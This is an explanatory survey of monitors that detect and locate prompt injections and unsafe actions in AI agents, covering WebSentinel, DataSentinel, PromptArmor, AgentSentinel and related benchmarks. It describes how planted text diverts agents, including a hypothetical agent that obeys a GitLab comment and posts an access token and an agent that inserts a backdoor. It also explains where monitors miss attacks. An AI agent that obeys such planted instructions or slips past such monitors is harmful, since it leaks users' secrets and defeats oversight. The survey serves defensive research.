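# Runtime monitors that detect and locate injected instructions and unsafe actions in AI agents

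## What are these monitors looking for, and where in an agent's run do they look?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. Given a request, it chooses an action (a click, a shell command, a call to some other program), reads the result, called an observation, and chooses again. *AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits the loop into three parts: the model proposes actions, a scheduler passes them on, and a caller runs the tools and appends their output to the agent's context, the text the model works from. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. A step is one action with its observation, and a trajectory is the full record of a run, from the user's request through every step.

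A monitor is a component outside the agent that inspects its inputs, actions or trajectory and can raise an alarm. Some monitors look for text that an attacker planted in what the agent reads, while others look for actions that would do harm, whatever their cause. The two overlap a lot, but an agent can delete the wrong folder without being attacked, or read a planted instruction and continue its task.

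### Why planted text works

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack under the name indirect prompt injection. The attacker leaves instructions in a webpage, an email or a code repository for someone else's agent to retrieve, and never prompts the model directly.

Prompt injection works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved page all reach the language model as text in one sequence. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) explain in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that applications cannot reliably preserve the boundary between instructions and data inside that sequence. Greshake and colleagues compare processing untrusted text in such applications to executing arbitrary code.

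Developers try to mark the boundary with chat formats that label which text came from the user and which from a tool. Some labs also train models to give tool output the lowest priority (the "instruction hierarchy"). These measures do not reliably stop injected instructions. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on working copies of GitLab and a Reddit-style forum. Even when the models were trained on the instruction hierarchy and the webpage text appeared only in the lowest-priority messages, planted text diverted the agent in 54 to 86 per cent of cases.

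Those models were GPT-4o-mini and o1, and newer models resist attacks better. According to *ceLLMate* (2025), a paper on sandboxing browser agents, WASP's fixed attacks are no longer a demanding test of defences. But in the experiments of *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), 14.6 to 29.2 per cent of WASP's GitLab attacks and 36.1 to 61.1 per cent of its forum attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, depending on the model. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) argue in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that neither training nor safety classifiers can rule out a successful injection. This also applies to most monitors, since most are classifiers.

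### One run, step by step

GitLab is a website where software teams store code and discuss bugs and requests in threads called issues. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the open issues in her project. The agent has a browser logged in to her GitLab account and a terminal on her computer. An outsider has commented on one issue with an instruction to post the project's access token, a string that lets anyone who has it act on the project without a password.

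| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the list of issues | Three open issues |
| 2 | Open issue 1 | A bug report and two replies |
| 3 | Open issue 2 | A feature request, and the outsider's comment |
| 4 | Run the project's diagnostic script in the terminal | The script's output, which includes the access token |
| 5 | Post a comment on issue 2 containing the token | GitLab publishes the comment |
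| 6 | Open issue 3 | A question about the documentation |

After step 6 the agent sends the user a short, accurate summary of the three issues.

The run is made up, but its attacker has the same powers as the one in WASP. Both can open issues and post comments without breaking into GitLab, but they cannot change the page layout, create pop-ups or edit what other people wrote. Stealing an access token is also one of the attacker's goals in WASP.

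### Four places to look

A monitor's earliest chance to catch the injection comes during step 3, after GitLab has sent the page and before the agent reads it. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that picks out the parts of a webpage that could carry an injection, such as comments and issues, and asks a language model whether each one fits the rest of the page. At this point the operator can still prevent any harm by removing the comment before giving the agent the page. But the monitor has only the page as evidence, so it can't determine whether the agent would have followed the comment's instruction. It also checks only webpages, so it would have missed the instruction if the outsider had planted it in a file that the diagnostic script prints.

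A monitor can instead inspect each action after the agent has chosen it and before it runs. *ShieldAgent* (2025) presents a system that does this by checking the proposed action against rules from written policies, working out which of the rules' conditions are true. By step 4 the comment is already in the agent's context and has changed what the agent does next, so an action check is too late to prevent the hijacking, but it can still prevent the leak. To do so, it needs more than the name of the action, because posting a comment on GitLab is ordinary and only the content of this one is a problem. Clicks are even harder to judge, because a click is harmless in form, as Seip and colleagues observe, and its effect depends on what is under the cursor.

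Actions also have consequences that their text doesn't show. Step 4 says only "run the diagnostic script", but the script opens a file of credentials. Hu and colleagues point out that an agent's records typically hold a tool's name, inputs and outputs, while a single tool call can start several processes on the computer. AgentSentinel works at the level of these processes. It suspends a sensitive operation, such as opening a file or a network connection, audits it against the agent's task, and then resumes or terminates the process. By then the script has started, and anything it did earlier isn't undone, but the token hasn't reached the agent. Step 5 would be harder to judge from the operating system alone, where posting a comment looks much like loading an issue because both are traffic to the same server.

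Finally, a monitor can read the whole trajectory once the run is over. In *AgentDoG*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained guard models (language models that give safety verdicts) to judge complete runs and name the kind of failure they contain. A monitor has the most evidence at this point, because it can compare the comment, the script and the post with a request for only a summary. But the token is already public, so the user can only revoke it, delete the comment and report the outsider's account. An operator could also run a trajectory monitor after every step and halt the run before the next one, but this requires many more model calls, and the monitor has to judge from partial evidence.

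### What an alarm points to

A bare "unsafe" doesn't give the user much to act on, and monitors differ in what they deliver beyond it.

Detection means determining whether a page is contaminated or a run is unsafe. Localization means identifying the part responsible, which might be an outsider's comment for a page monitor or step 5 of the run for a trajectory monitor. Wang and colleagues want localization partly for forensics, because investigators can trace a malicious comment to the account that posted it.

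Diagnosis sorts the failure into categories. AgentDoG's scheme has separate labels for where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. The GitLab run would probably be labeled as indirect prompt injection, unauthorized information disclosure, and either a privacy or security harm. A leaked token is arguably both, and this kind of overlap is partly why diagnosis is harder than detection.

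Attribution starts from one action, such as the post in step 5, and scores how much each earlier step or sentence contributed to it. The scores don't show whether anything went wrong. One can also use attribution to ask why the agent opened issue 3, in which case the user's request should score highest.

Blocking is also separate from detection. A monitor can detect the leak perfectly and only log it. It can also block with very little analysis, for instance by refusing every operation that touches a credentials file.

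### Present or obeyed

If the agent instead reads the outsider's comment at step 3, ignores it and goes on to issue 3, should a monitor raise an alarm?

A page monitor should flag a page containing an injected instruction even if the agent ignores it, because Wang and colleagues define a contaminated page as one that a prompt injection attack has compromised, whatever the agent does afterwards. A trajectory monitor should not flag the run. In ATBench, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues use, a run in which the agent ignores an indirect injection is labelled "safe". Two good monitors can therefore give opposite verdicts on the same run, and anyone who scores them against the same labels will wrongly conclude that one of them is broken.

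In practice, far more injected instructions are present than are obeyed. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion URLs from a public web crawl, added two smaller sources, and confirmed 15,387 injections. Of the 12,075 injections from the crawl, site operators had placed about four fifths on their own sites, and only 220 (1.8 per cent) were in user comments and posts like the one in the GitLab example. When 13 models were tested on summarising pages, compliance peaked at 8 per cent, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the input kept the page's structure.

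Many of these injections are crude (the most common template is a request for a list of random numbers), so the low rates are weak evidence about how often a determined attacker could hijack an agent. The rates do suggest that most of a page monitor's correct alarms on the open web would be about text the agent would have ignored anyway.

An agent may also follow an injected instruction only partway. Evtimov and colleagues measured how often injections diverted agents from the user's task and how often the agents achieved the attacker's goal. The rates ranged from 16 to 86 per cent for diversion and from 0 to 17 per cent for completion. Agents often started on the attacker's goal but failed to finish it, which the paper calls "security through incompetence". This protection should weaken as agents improve. Among the agents compared, o1 scored highest on ordinary web tasks and also completed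 the most attacks.

An agent that runs the script at step 4 and then fails to post anything falls between the two rates. Liu and colleagues count a run as unsafe if any step is unsafe, so a trajectory monitor could reasonably flag that run even though nothing leaked.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose someone tests a page monitor on 1,000 pages, of which 100 contain an injection. The counts are invented.

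| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated pages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean pages | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of contaminated pages that the monitor fails to flag, here 10 out of 100, or 10 per cent. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean pages that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5 per cent. Recall is the share of contaminated pages that it flags, which is one minus the FNR, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 90 out of 135, or about 67 per cent. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.77 here and drops sharply if either is low. For a trajectory monitor the definitions are the same, with unsafe and safe runs in place of contaminated and clean pages.

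Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test. If the same monitor checks 100,000 pages that include the same 100 contaminated ones, its FNR and FPR don't change, but it raises about 5,000 false alarms and its precision falls below 2 per cent.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. It measures the agent, either alone or together with its monitor. If the agent alone follows 30 of the 100 injections, the ASR is 30 per cent. If the monitor withholds every page it flags, and the agent follows 3 of the 10 injections that get through, the ASR falls to 3 per cent, while the monitor's FNR is still 10 per cent. A low ASR may therefore come from a good monitor, a model that resists injections, or an agent that isn't capable enough to carry out the attack.

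### Why chat filters miss the leak

Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard were developed for chatbots, before agents became common. Liu and colleagues describe these models' task as judging whether the final message of a conversation is safe. In the GitLab run, the final message is a safe, accurate summary of three issues, but the leak happened in step 5, which a verdict on that message doesn't cover.

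For a trajectory with steps t₁ to tₙ, Liu and colleagues set a different task:

unsafe run ⇔ Unsafe(tᵢ) is true for at least one i

ATBench contains 500 synthetic runs, half of them unsafe, with an average length of about nine turns. Among the existing guard models tested on it, Llama Guard 3 raised no false alarms but caught only 17 of the 250 unsafe runs, a recall of 6.8 per cent. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard also raised no false alarms, and their recall was 16.4 and 10.8 per cent respectively.

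They attribute this to the models often overlooking unsafe intermediate steps. They also suspect the training data, which consisted mostly of single prompts and short dialogues rather than long logs of tool calls. The scores don't distinguish between the two causes. PolyGuard, another older guard, did not fail in this way. It caught 87.6 per cent of the unsafe runs, though nearly a third of its alarms were false.

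Running a chat filter on every message, rather than only the last, would probably help less than it seems. On their own, the command "Run the diagnostic script" and a comment containing a string of random characters are both harmless. Step 5 is unsafe because the string came from step 4 and the user had asked only for a summary. A filter that checks one message at a time has access to neither fact.

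## How can injected content be found in a webpage before the agent acts on it?

Webpages contain many legitimate instructions. Checkout forms have fields for card numbers, pop-ups have buttons to click, and a GitLab maintainer may ask someone to run a script and paste the output. A monitor that reads the page before the agent does has to separate the attacker's text from these instructions. Most methods published in 2025 look for text that gives a language model orders. WebSentinel (Wang et al., February 2026) instead takes the parts of a page where known attacks place their content and checks whether each part belongs on the page.

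### Looking for text that gives orders

DataSentinel relies on a language model that is unusually easy to hijack. It builds on an older trick called known-answer detection. The monitor generates a random string, the secret key, and instructs a detection model to repeat the key once while ignoring the text that follows. Then comes the text under suspicion. On clean text the model should print the key. If the text contains an instruction that takes over, the model does something else and the key is missing. With g as the detection model, the rule is:

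flag the text ⇔ secret key ∉ g(instruction, text)

Ordinary models resist some injections and still print the key, so the contaminated text passes. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore fine-tunes the detection model to be more vulnerable to injection. Training alternates between two opposing steps. One step optimizes injected prompts to hijack the application's model while the detection model still prints the key. The other updates the detection model so that it fails to print the key on those prompts but still prints it on clean text.

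In tests of DataSentinel on seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarization, the false positive rate was close to zero and the false negative rate never exceeded 7 per cent. DataSentinel did worse when the attacker's task was the same as the user's, for instance when both were spam detection and the attacker only wanted a different answer. Such an attack can work without a new instruction, so the injected text may not divert the detection model from its task.

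In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prompt an off-the-shelf model, with no further training, to decide whether a text contains an injection and, if it does, to copy out the injected part. A program then deletes that part from the text, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation. They tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 629 attack scenarios in which agents use simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tools. With GPT-4o as the guard, the method flagged 0.07 per cent of the clean tool outputs and missed 0.23 per cent of the contaminated ones, while DataSentinel missed 48.78 per cent. GPT-3.5 did much worse as the guard, missing 15.74 per cent of the contaminated outputs and flagging 11.24 per cent of the clean ones.

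The agents in these tests ran on GPT-4.1. Without a defence, at least one of four attacks succeeded in 54.53 per cent of cases. When GPT-4.1 also served as the guard, none of the attacks succeeded. So a model can recognise injections that it would follow as an agent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same with fifteen models in *BrowseSafe++*. In 74.15 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, it flagged the same page in a separate classification test. This is probably the best argument for a separate monitor, even one that runs on the same model as the agent.

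A third approach is to train a classifier on webpages. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) wrapped anonymised text from real sites in generated HTML and gave every page harmless elements that resemble attacks. They then planted injections in some pages, in places such as hidden fields, footers and table cells. Their fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 0.904 on 3,680 test pages. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extra reasoning, reached 0.855 and 0.863. The fine-tuned model had an advantage because it had trained on 11,039 pages from the same generator.

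### Finding where the injection begins and ends

DataSentinel and BrowseSafe give one verdict for a whole text. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a text already known to be contaminated and looks for the injected span.

PromptLocate first splits the text into segments. It represents each word as an embedding (the list of numbers a language model uses for that word) and splits the text wherever the embeddings of two neighbouring words differ too much. A split can fall in the middle of a sentence, which helps separate the attacker's words from other text in the same sentence.

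PromptLocate then searches for segments that contain instructions, using a version of DataSentinel retrained on fragments. Suppose the text of a GitLab page is split into ten segments and the attacker's instruction is in segment 7. The detector does not flag segments 1 to 6 together but does flag segments 1 to 7, so PromptLocate marks segment 7. It removes that segment and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags the remaining text. Testing growing groups of segments helps because an instruction may be split across several segments, none of which looks suspicious alone.

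An injection can also include content for the instruction to work on, such as the text of a fake review to post. This content gives no orders, so the detector tends to miss it. PromptLocate looks for it in the segments after a marked instruction, on the assumption that it will fit badly with the rest of the text. For a candidate stretch that ends at segment j, it computes a contextual inconsistency score:

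CIS(j) = log P(rest | before) − log P(rest | before, candidate)

Here "before" means the user's task and the clean text ahead of the marked instruction, and "rest" means the text after the candidate, up to the next marked instruction, if any. A small language model (GPT-2 in the experiments) supplies the probabilities. A positive score means the rest is harder to predict with the candidate in place than without it. PromptLocate marks the shortest candidate that has a positive score and whose removal leaves text that the detector passes. If no candidate qualifies, it marks the whole stretch.

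All of this depends on the search for instructions. If the detector doesn't find one, PromptLocate has nowhere to start.

### Attacks that give no orders

Some attacks on web agents contain no explicit instruction to detect. In EIA, a website's owner adds a form or a copy of an existing field, so that the agent types the user's personal details into the wrong box. The added text can look like an ordinary label. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found explicit instructions in only 62 of 248 EIA text segments, and PromptArmor caught 92 per cent of those 62 and none of the rest. DataSentinel has a similar difficulty, since it detects an injection when its model fails to repeat a secret key, and a field label contains no instruction that would cause that failure.

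Another attack, WebInject, uses a script to change a page's pixel values without changing its wording. The changes are too slight for people to notice, but they may cause an agent that works from screenshots to take the action the attacker chose.

WAInjectBench includes detectors that judge a page's screenshot instead of its text. One prompts GPT-4o for a yes-or-no answer. Another is LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary photographs and 1,000 malicious images, none of them from attacks on web agents. A screenshot makes a large pop-up obvious even if its wording is unremarkable. Screenshots are much less useful against EIA, whose fields match the page's layout, or WebInject, whose changes are too faint to see.

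### How WebSentinel judges a page

WebSentinel works from the page's HTML, the code that a browser turns into the visible page. In Step I it extracts eight types of segment:

- forms
- duplicate elements
- pop-ups
- comments
- GitLab issues
- emails
- messages
- scripts that modify pixels

Fixed code patterns are enough for seven of the eight. HTML marks forms with their own tag, GitLab and Reddit give comments recognisable class names, duplicate elements share an identifier, and pixel changes go through a particular browser function. Pop-ups have no standard form, so a language model, called the extractor, reads the HTML and looks for evidence such as overlay styling and a close button. Wang and colleagues tested pop-up detection on 70 clean pages with about 105 pop-ups. Code patterns alone found 1 per cent of them, a simple prompt found 64.8 per cent, and the final prompt, which defines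 a pop-up and gives examples of near misses, found them all.

In Step II, a second language model, the analyzer, receives each segment along with the segment's type and a pruned copy of the page. Pruning removes scripts, styling and repeated menus, and then whatever is irrelevant to that type of segment. For a comment, it keeps the main post and the chain of replies around the comment.

The analyzer first describes what the page is for and what the segment does. It then answers a series of yes-or-no questions with evidence for each. Four general checks apply to every type:

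- whether another element has the same identifier
- whether something on the page already serves the same purpose
- whether the segment misleads or pressures the reader
- whether it tries to collect sensitive data

Further checks depend on the type. For a pop-up, the analyzer checks whether it can be dismissed and whether it forces the visitor to another site. A last check guards against false alarms by clearing segments that look normal for that kind of page, such as a neutrally worded card form at a checkout. If the analyzer judges any segment contaminated, WebSentinel classifies the whole page as contaminated and reports that segment as the location.

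On the GitLab page in the example run, Step I would extract the feature request and the outsider's comment. The analyzer would receive the comment with the feature request it replies to. The duplicate checks should find nothing. But the comment asks for an access token, and the type-specific check for comments covers both requests for secrets and text that reads like an injected instruction. WebSentinel should therefore flag the comment but not the feature request.

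The analyzer doesn't receive the user's request for a summary, so its verdict on the page can serve any agent that reads the page. The drawback is that some instructions are appropriate only for certain tasks, and WebSentinel has no information about the agent's task.

### Results on 4,950 pages

Wang and colleagues collected 3,698 contaminated pages from five attacks: 2,542 from EIA, 712 from WebInject, 216 from the Pop-up attack (which lures agents into clicking), 144 from VPI (planted pop-ups, emails and messages) and 84 from WASP (comments and issues). The dataset also includes 1,252 clean pages in five categories for comparison. WebSentinel used GPT-4o for both of its steps, and PromptArmor also used GPT-4o. DataSentinel and BrowseSafe used their published models.

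The table gives the FNR for each attack and the highest FPR in any of the five clean categories, all in per cent.

| Method | EIA | Pop-up | WASP | WebInject | VPI | Highest FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| PromptArmor | 1.8 | 65.3 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 20.1 | 12.9 |
| BrowseSafe | 74.3 | 86.6 | 7.1 | 89.0 | 10.4 | 10.3 |
| DataSentinel | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.5 | 79.2 | 100.0 |
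| GPT-4o on screenshots | 84.7 | 24.5 | 7.1 | 99.9 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA on screenshots | 76.9 | 42.1 | 42.9 | 96.4 | 89.0 | 41.6 |

WebSentinel's published accuracy is 99.1 per cent, compared with 87.1 per cent for PromptArmor, the best of the existing methods. More than half of this 12-point gap comes from the Pop-up attack alone. The published figures are plain averages over the ten categories, so WASP's 84 pages count as much as EIA's 2,542. Pooling all the pages gives about 99.0 per cent for WebSentinel and 93.2 per cent for PromptArmor. This roughly halves the gap, but PromptArmor still misclassifies about seven times as many pages, roughly 339 compared with 48.

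DataSentinel's zeros are misleading because it flagged not only every EIA page but also every clean page from Mind2Web, the dataset on which EIA's pages are based. On WebInject it flagged 28.5 per cent of the attacked pages and 28.5 per cent of the same pages before the attack, so its verdicts did not help distinguish attacked pages from clean ones. On AgentDojo, by contrast, it missed about half the injections and raised almost no false alarms. The false alarms on webpages probably arise because the model was trained to be easily distracted, so it fails to repeat the key on any long page full of buttons and prompts.

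Wang and colleagues attribute much of the text-based methods' difficulty to attacks without explicit instructions. This may explain BrowseSafe's results on EIA and WebInject. It explains PromptArmor's results less well, because PromptArmor caught 98.2 per cent of the EIA pages and did worst on the Pop-up attack, whose texts all contain explicit instructions. The EIA result is also surprising because PromptArmor caught none of the EIA segments that lacked instructions in WAInjectBench. Perhaps PromptArmor did better on full pages because they include code that reveals the planted field, while WAInjectBench supplied only the text of each segment.

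Pages with more segments offer more chances for a false alarm. The clean comment and issue pages have about 30 segments each. WebSentinel flagged about 0.1 per cent of the comments and forms on them, with at least one false alarm on 1.4 per cent of the pages. When Wang and colleagues ran PromptArmor on the extracted segments one at a time, it flagged 3.3 per cent of the same comments and forms. If these errors were independent, more than half of the pages would have had at least one, but only 9.5 per cent did, so the false alarms evidently cluster on a few pages.

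### Scoring the location of an alarm

To score localization, Wang and colleagues use the Jaccard coefficient (JC). If S is the set of truly contaminated segments and S′ is the set that the monitor flagged, then

JC(S, S′) = |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|

Suppose the outsider's comment is the only contaminated segment on the GitLab page, and the monitor flags both that comment and a harmless reply. The contaminated set and the flagged set share one segment and contain two distinct segments in total, so the JC is 1/2, or 0.5. As detection, this result counts as fully correct. Flagging only the harmless reply would also count as a correct detection, but the JC would be 0.

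When both sets are empty, the formula would divide zero by zero, so Wang and colleagues set the score to 1. S is always empty on a clean page, so the score there is 1 if the monitor flags nothing and 0 if it flags anything. The average score over clean pages is therefore 1 − FPR. For example, WebSentinel has an FPR of 0.013 and a JC of 0.987 on the Mind2Web pages.

This affects the headline localization score, which is also 0.987. That score averages ten categories, but five of them are clean, so half of it repeats the false alarm results and doesn't measure how well a method finds an injection. On the five attacks alone, WebSentinel averages 0.985 and the runner-up, PromptArmor on extracted segments, averages 0.781. PromptArmor's average rises to 0.850 over all ten categories, so the headline score understates WebSentinel's advantage at localization. Wang and colleagues understate it a little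 further by giving the lead as 0.127, although their table shows 0.987 against 0.850, a difference of 0.137.

PromptLocate's JC averages only 0.194 on the five attacks, even under a generous rule that counts any overlap with a segment as a hit on the whole segment. Wang and colleagues ran it on the pages that DataSentinel had flagged, which included more than half of the clean ones. DataSentinel had flagged every clean Mind2Web page, and PromptLocate's JC on those pages was 0.

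### What each part contributes

Wang and colleagues removed parts of WebSentinel one at a time and measured the false negative rate (FNR) on EIA pages and the false positive rate (FPR) on the Mind2Web pages. The full system has an FNR of 1.2 per cent and an FPR of 1.3 per cent. Without Step I, the analyzer gets the whole page at once, and the rates rise to 62.3 and 39.5 per cent. They rise to 49.7 and 54.8 per cent without the page as context, and to 30.3 and 19.7 per cent when a plain yes-or-no question replaces the list of checks. Leaving out the pruning barely changes the FNR.

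Localization degrades even more than detection when the page is missing. The analyzer still flags about half of the EIA pages, but the JC drops from 0.981 to 0.179, so many of those alarms must mark the wrong segment or too many segments.

EIA was an unfortunate choice for testing whether WebSentinel needs both extraction and page context, because GPT-4o can evidently recognise EIA's planted fields when either is missing. PromptArmor, also running on GPT-4o, missed only 1.8 per cent of EIA pages when it read them whole, with no extraction. When it judged extracted segments without the page around them, it missed 1.2 per cent, the same as the full WebSentinel, though it flagged more clean Mind2Web pages (6.6 per cent). The 62.3 and 49.7 per cent results reflect how badly WebSentinel's own prompt does on input it wasn't written for.

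Extraction also made little difference to PromptArmor's overall accuracy, which averaged 87.1 per cent with or without Step I. With extraction, PromptArmor missed fewer injections but raised more false alarms on clean pop-ups. The Pop-up attack would have been a better subject for the ablations, because PromptArmor missed 55.6 per cent of those pages even with the extracted segments, while WebSentinel missed 0.9 per cent. Either the page context or the detailed checks must account for that gap, but the published comparison changes both at once and so cannot separate their effects.

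### Test pages from the same five attacks

WebSentinel may not do as well elsewhere, mainly because of its list of segment types. Wang and colleagues match every type to at least one of the five attacks that supplied all the contaminated test pages. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when an injection sits in some other part of a page, which Step I would not extract and the analyzer would never judge as a segment. Many of the patterns also depend on how particular sites write their code, so someone would have to add patterns for a forum that marks up its comments differently from Reddit and GitLab.

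BrowseSafe++ covers injections in eighteen kinds of location across twelve kinds of website. Chen and colleagues did not test WebSentinel, so its coverage of these injections is unknown.

None of the clean pages contains a duplicate element or a pixel-modifying script. A one-line rule that flags any page with such a script would therefore catch every WebInject page in this test with no false alarms. But ordinary pages, such as image editors and games, also use the browser function these scripts rely on, and the test doesn't measure how often WebSentinel would flag them.

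The clean pages in Wang and colleagues' test seem to have been generally easy to classify. PromptArmor with GPT-4o flagged fewer than 5 per cent of the pages in four of the five clean categories, whereas GPT-6 Astra, a far newer model, flagged 13.82 to 15.10 per cent of the clean pages in BrowseSafe++, depending on the page format. BrowseSafe++ contains 38,675 pairs, each made up of an attacked page and a copy of the same page without the injection. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection comes from a live website that a deployed browser agent had visited. Without the pairing, a detector could score well by recognising differences in topic or layout between attacked and clean pages. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the prompted models on BrowseSafe++, at about 0.91 to 0.92. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged fewer than 5 per cent of the clean copies, but its F1 was only 0.84 to 0.87.

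WebSentinel may not raise false alarms at GPT-6 Astra's rate, because Chen and colleagues gave the models a single detection prompt, without WebSentinel's extraction or its list of checks. Their clean copies also come from pages that had carried an injection, which may make them harder to judge than the pages an agent usually visits. A false alarm rate of 1.4 per cent or less still needs to be confirmed on copies like these.

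Chen and colleagues also trained a small text classifier on their pairs of clean and attacked pages, with a penalty whenever the attacked copy didn't score sufficiently higher than the clean one. On HTML, it reached an F1 of 0.983 and flagged 1.35 per cent of clean pages. On Markdown versions of the same pages, it flagged 7.40 per cent of the clean ones. Its test pages come from the same collection as its training pages, so it may do worse on other attacks. The earlier BrowseSafe classifier had an F1 of 0.904 on its own benchmark but missed between 74 and 89 per cent of the pages from three of Wang and colleagues' five attacks.

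Fixed test pages also leave out attackers who revise an injection after it fails. Chen and colleagues tested agents without a monitor and found that injections copied from the web succeeded on at most 4 per cent of tasks with any agent, while revised ones succeeded on 30.66 to 95.41 per cent. When Wang and colleagues ran an adaptive attack against WebSentinel on VPI pages, its false negative rate rose only from 0.7 to 2.0 per cent. The attack success rate was 64.0 per cent without the monitor and 6.0 per cent with it.

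This is encouraging, but the two results seem inconsistent. If WebSentinel withholds every page it flags, an attack can succeed only on a page it misses, so the ASR should not exceed the FNR. Here the ASR is three times as high, which suggests the two rates come from different sets of attempts. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of pages either. All three rates measured under the adaptive attack are consistent with a sample of 50 pages, in which case the 2.0 per cent is a single page.

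## How can a dangerous operation be stopped while the agent is running?

Checking webpages doesn't help when the danger comes from a program that the agent runs. The agent's log may not show it either, because it records the tool call but not the processes (running programs) that the call starts. Even a command that prints a file starts two processes: the shell that interprets the command and a small program that prints the file. Both may open configuration files that the command doesn't mention.

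In one of Hu and colleagues' test tasks, the user asked the agent to view a temporary file with an unfamiliar tool. The agent's command looked harmless, but the tool executed whatever it received, which is dangerous if the file contains malicious code. A monitor that reads only the command is unlikely to detect this danger.

An agent's log and the operating system's log can each look harmless when the agent has done something dangerous. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that sets out to tidy some code, reads a malicious page and adds a backdoor instead. The agent's log records only a script that ran successfully, and the system's log records only a shell writing to a file. AgentSight links the two by matching the model's replies to the system events that follow them, but it doesn't stop the process. AgentSentinel also combines the two kinds of record, and it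 can stop the process.

### Inside AgentSentinel

AgentSentinel has four components: a client inside the agent, a monitoring server, a tracer and an auditor. The client is a 170-line Python package that developers add to an existing agent. When the agent is about to use a tool, the client sends the server the tool call and any new messages in the conversation. The client doesn't delay the tool call while the server works.

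The monitoring server turns on tracing and gives the auditor the conversation. Its protocol has a command to start tracing but none to stop it, so a hijacked agent can't use the protocol to end the monitoring.

The tracer works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program must go through to open a file or a network connection. Hu and colleagues placed 16 probes there, using Linux's security hooks and eBPF, a feature for running small, verified programs inside the kernel. The probes cover three kinds of activity:

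- processes: starting, exiting, and sending signals such as the one that ends another process
- files: opening, removing and renaming
- network: connecting to another machine, and listening for and accepting connections

The tracer also records domain name lookups, so the auditor gets a name such as gitlab.com and not just a numerical address. It records whether a process opened a file for reading or writing, but not what the process wrote.

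The tracer monitors only the agent's process and its descendants. It counts the agent as level 1, a program the agent starts as level 2, and so on. In the experiments, it could suspend processes down to level 4 but only logged what deeper ones did.

The auditor decides whether a suspended process may continue. It applies fixed rules to clear cases and uses a language model for the rest.

### From interception to verdict

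In step 4 of the GitLab run, the agent runs a diagnostic script that opens a file of credentials. With AgentSentinel in place, this would go roughly as follows:

1. The client reports the tool call, and the agent's shell starts the script.
2. The script opens the credentials file. A probe registers the event, and the tracer suspends the script's process.
3. The auditor applies its rules, which cover things like attempts to shut down the monitor. None of them settles this case.
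4. A language model updates a short summary of the agent's task from the new messages. If the task has changed, the auditor discards the approvals it stored for the old one.
5. The auditor checks whether a stored approval covers the operation.
6. If none does, a language model receives the task summary, the operation, and the chain of processes from the agent down to the script, with each one's command, files and connections. It returns a verdict, an explanation and a list of operations to approve in future.
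7. AgentSentinel resumes the process or terminates it. If the tool then returns an error, the client adds a security alert to the error message.

The auditor should refuse here, because summarising issues doesn't require credentials. But it might not, since a diagnostic script can have a good reason to open credentials, such as checking that a login still works. The task summary could also be wrong, because by step 4 the conversation includes the outsider's comment. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, malicious text misled the summariser running on GPT-4o.

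The alert gives the agent a chance to find another way to do its task. When a user asked an agent to delete every subfolder with a certain name, AgentSentinel blocked a bulk deletion command because links inside the folder might lead to critical system files. The agent then listed the subfolders and deleted them one by one. Hu and colleagues present this as detecting a novel threat, but it could equally be called a false alarm, since the user had asked for the deletion and, as they note, the command follows links only in a special case.

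### Free choices, guarded effects

Hu and colleagues describe the design formally. An action a changes the agent's context c and the environment o (files, processes and anything else outside the agent). The action counts as safe only if everything it sets off is safe:

safe(a) ⇔ safe(e) for every sensitive operation e that a causes

AgentSentinel then treats the three parts differently:

| Part | If a is safe | If a is unsafe |
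|---|---|---|
| Action a | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Context c | Updated as usual | Updated, with a security alert |
| Environment o | All effects of a | Only the effects before termination |

The agent can request any tool call, and AgentSentinel intervenes only in what the call does. This makes AgentSentinel easy to add to an existing agent, because it never has to rewrite a prompt or choose a different action. The drawback, shown in the last cell of the table, is that if a script uploads a file and then attempts something that triggers a refusal, the upload is not undone.

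### Stored approvals and the time limit

A process stays suspended while the language model audits it, so AgentSentinel minimizes calls to the model. In 60 test tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent made 525 tool calls, which produced 4,990 operations for the auditor to decide on. The auditor used rules to decide 56 per cent of them, stored approvals for 14 per cent, and the language model for the remaining 30 per cent.

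The stored approvals come from the model's earlier verdicts and have three classes. "Safe for next time" covers a single repeat, "safe for this task" lasts until the auditor notices a change of task, and "universally safe" applies to all tasks. An approval for a file includes its path and the kind of access. If the approval covers execution, the auditor also lets later processes start from that file.

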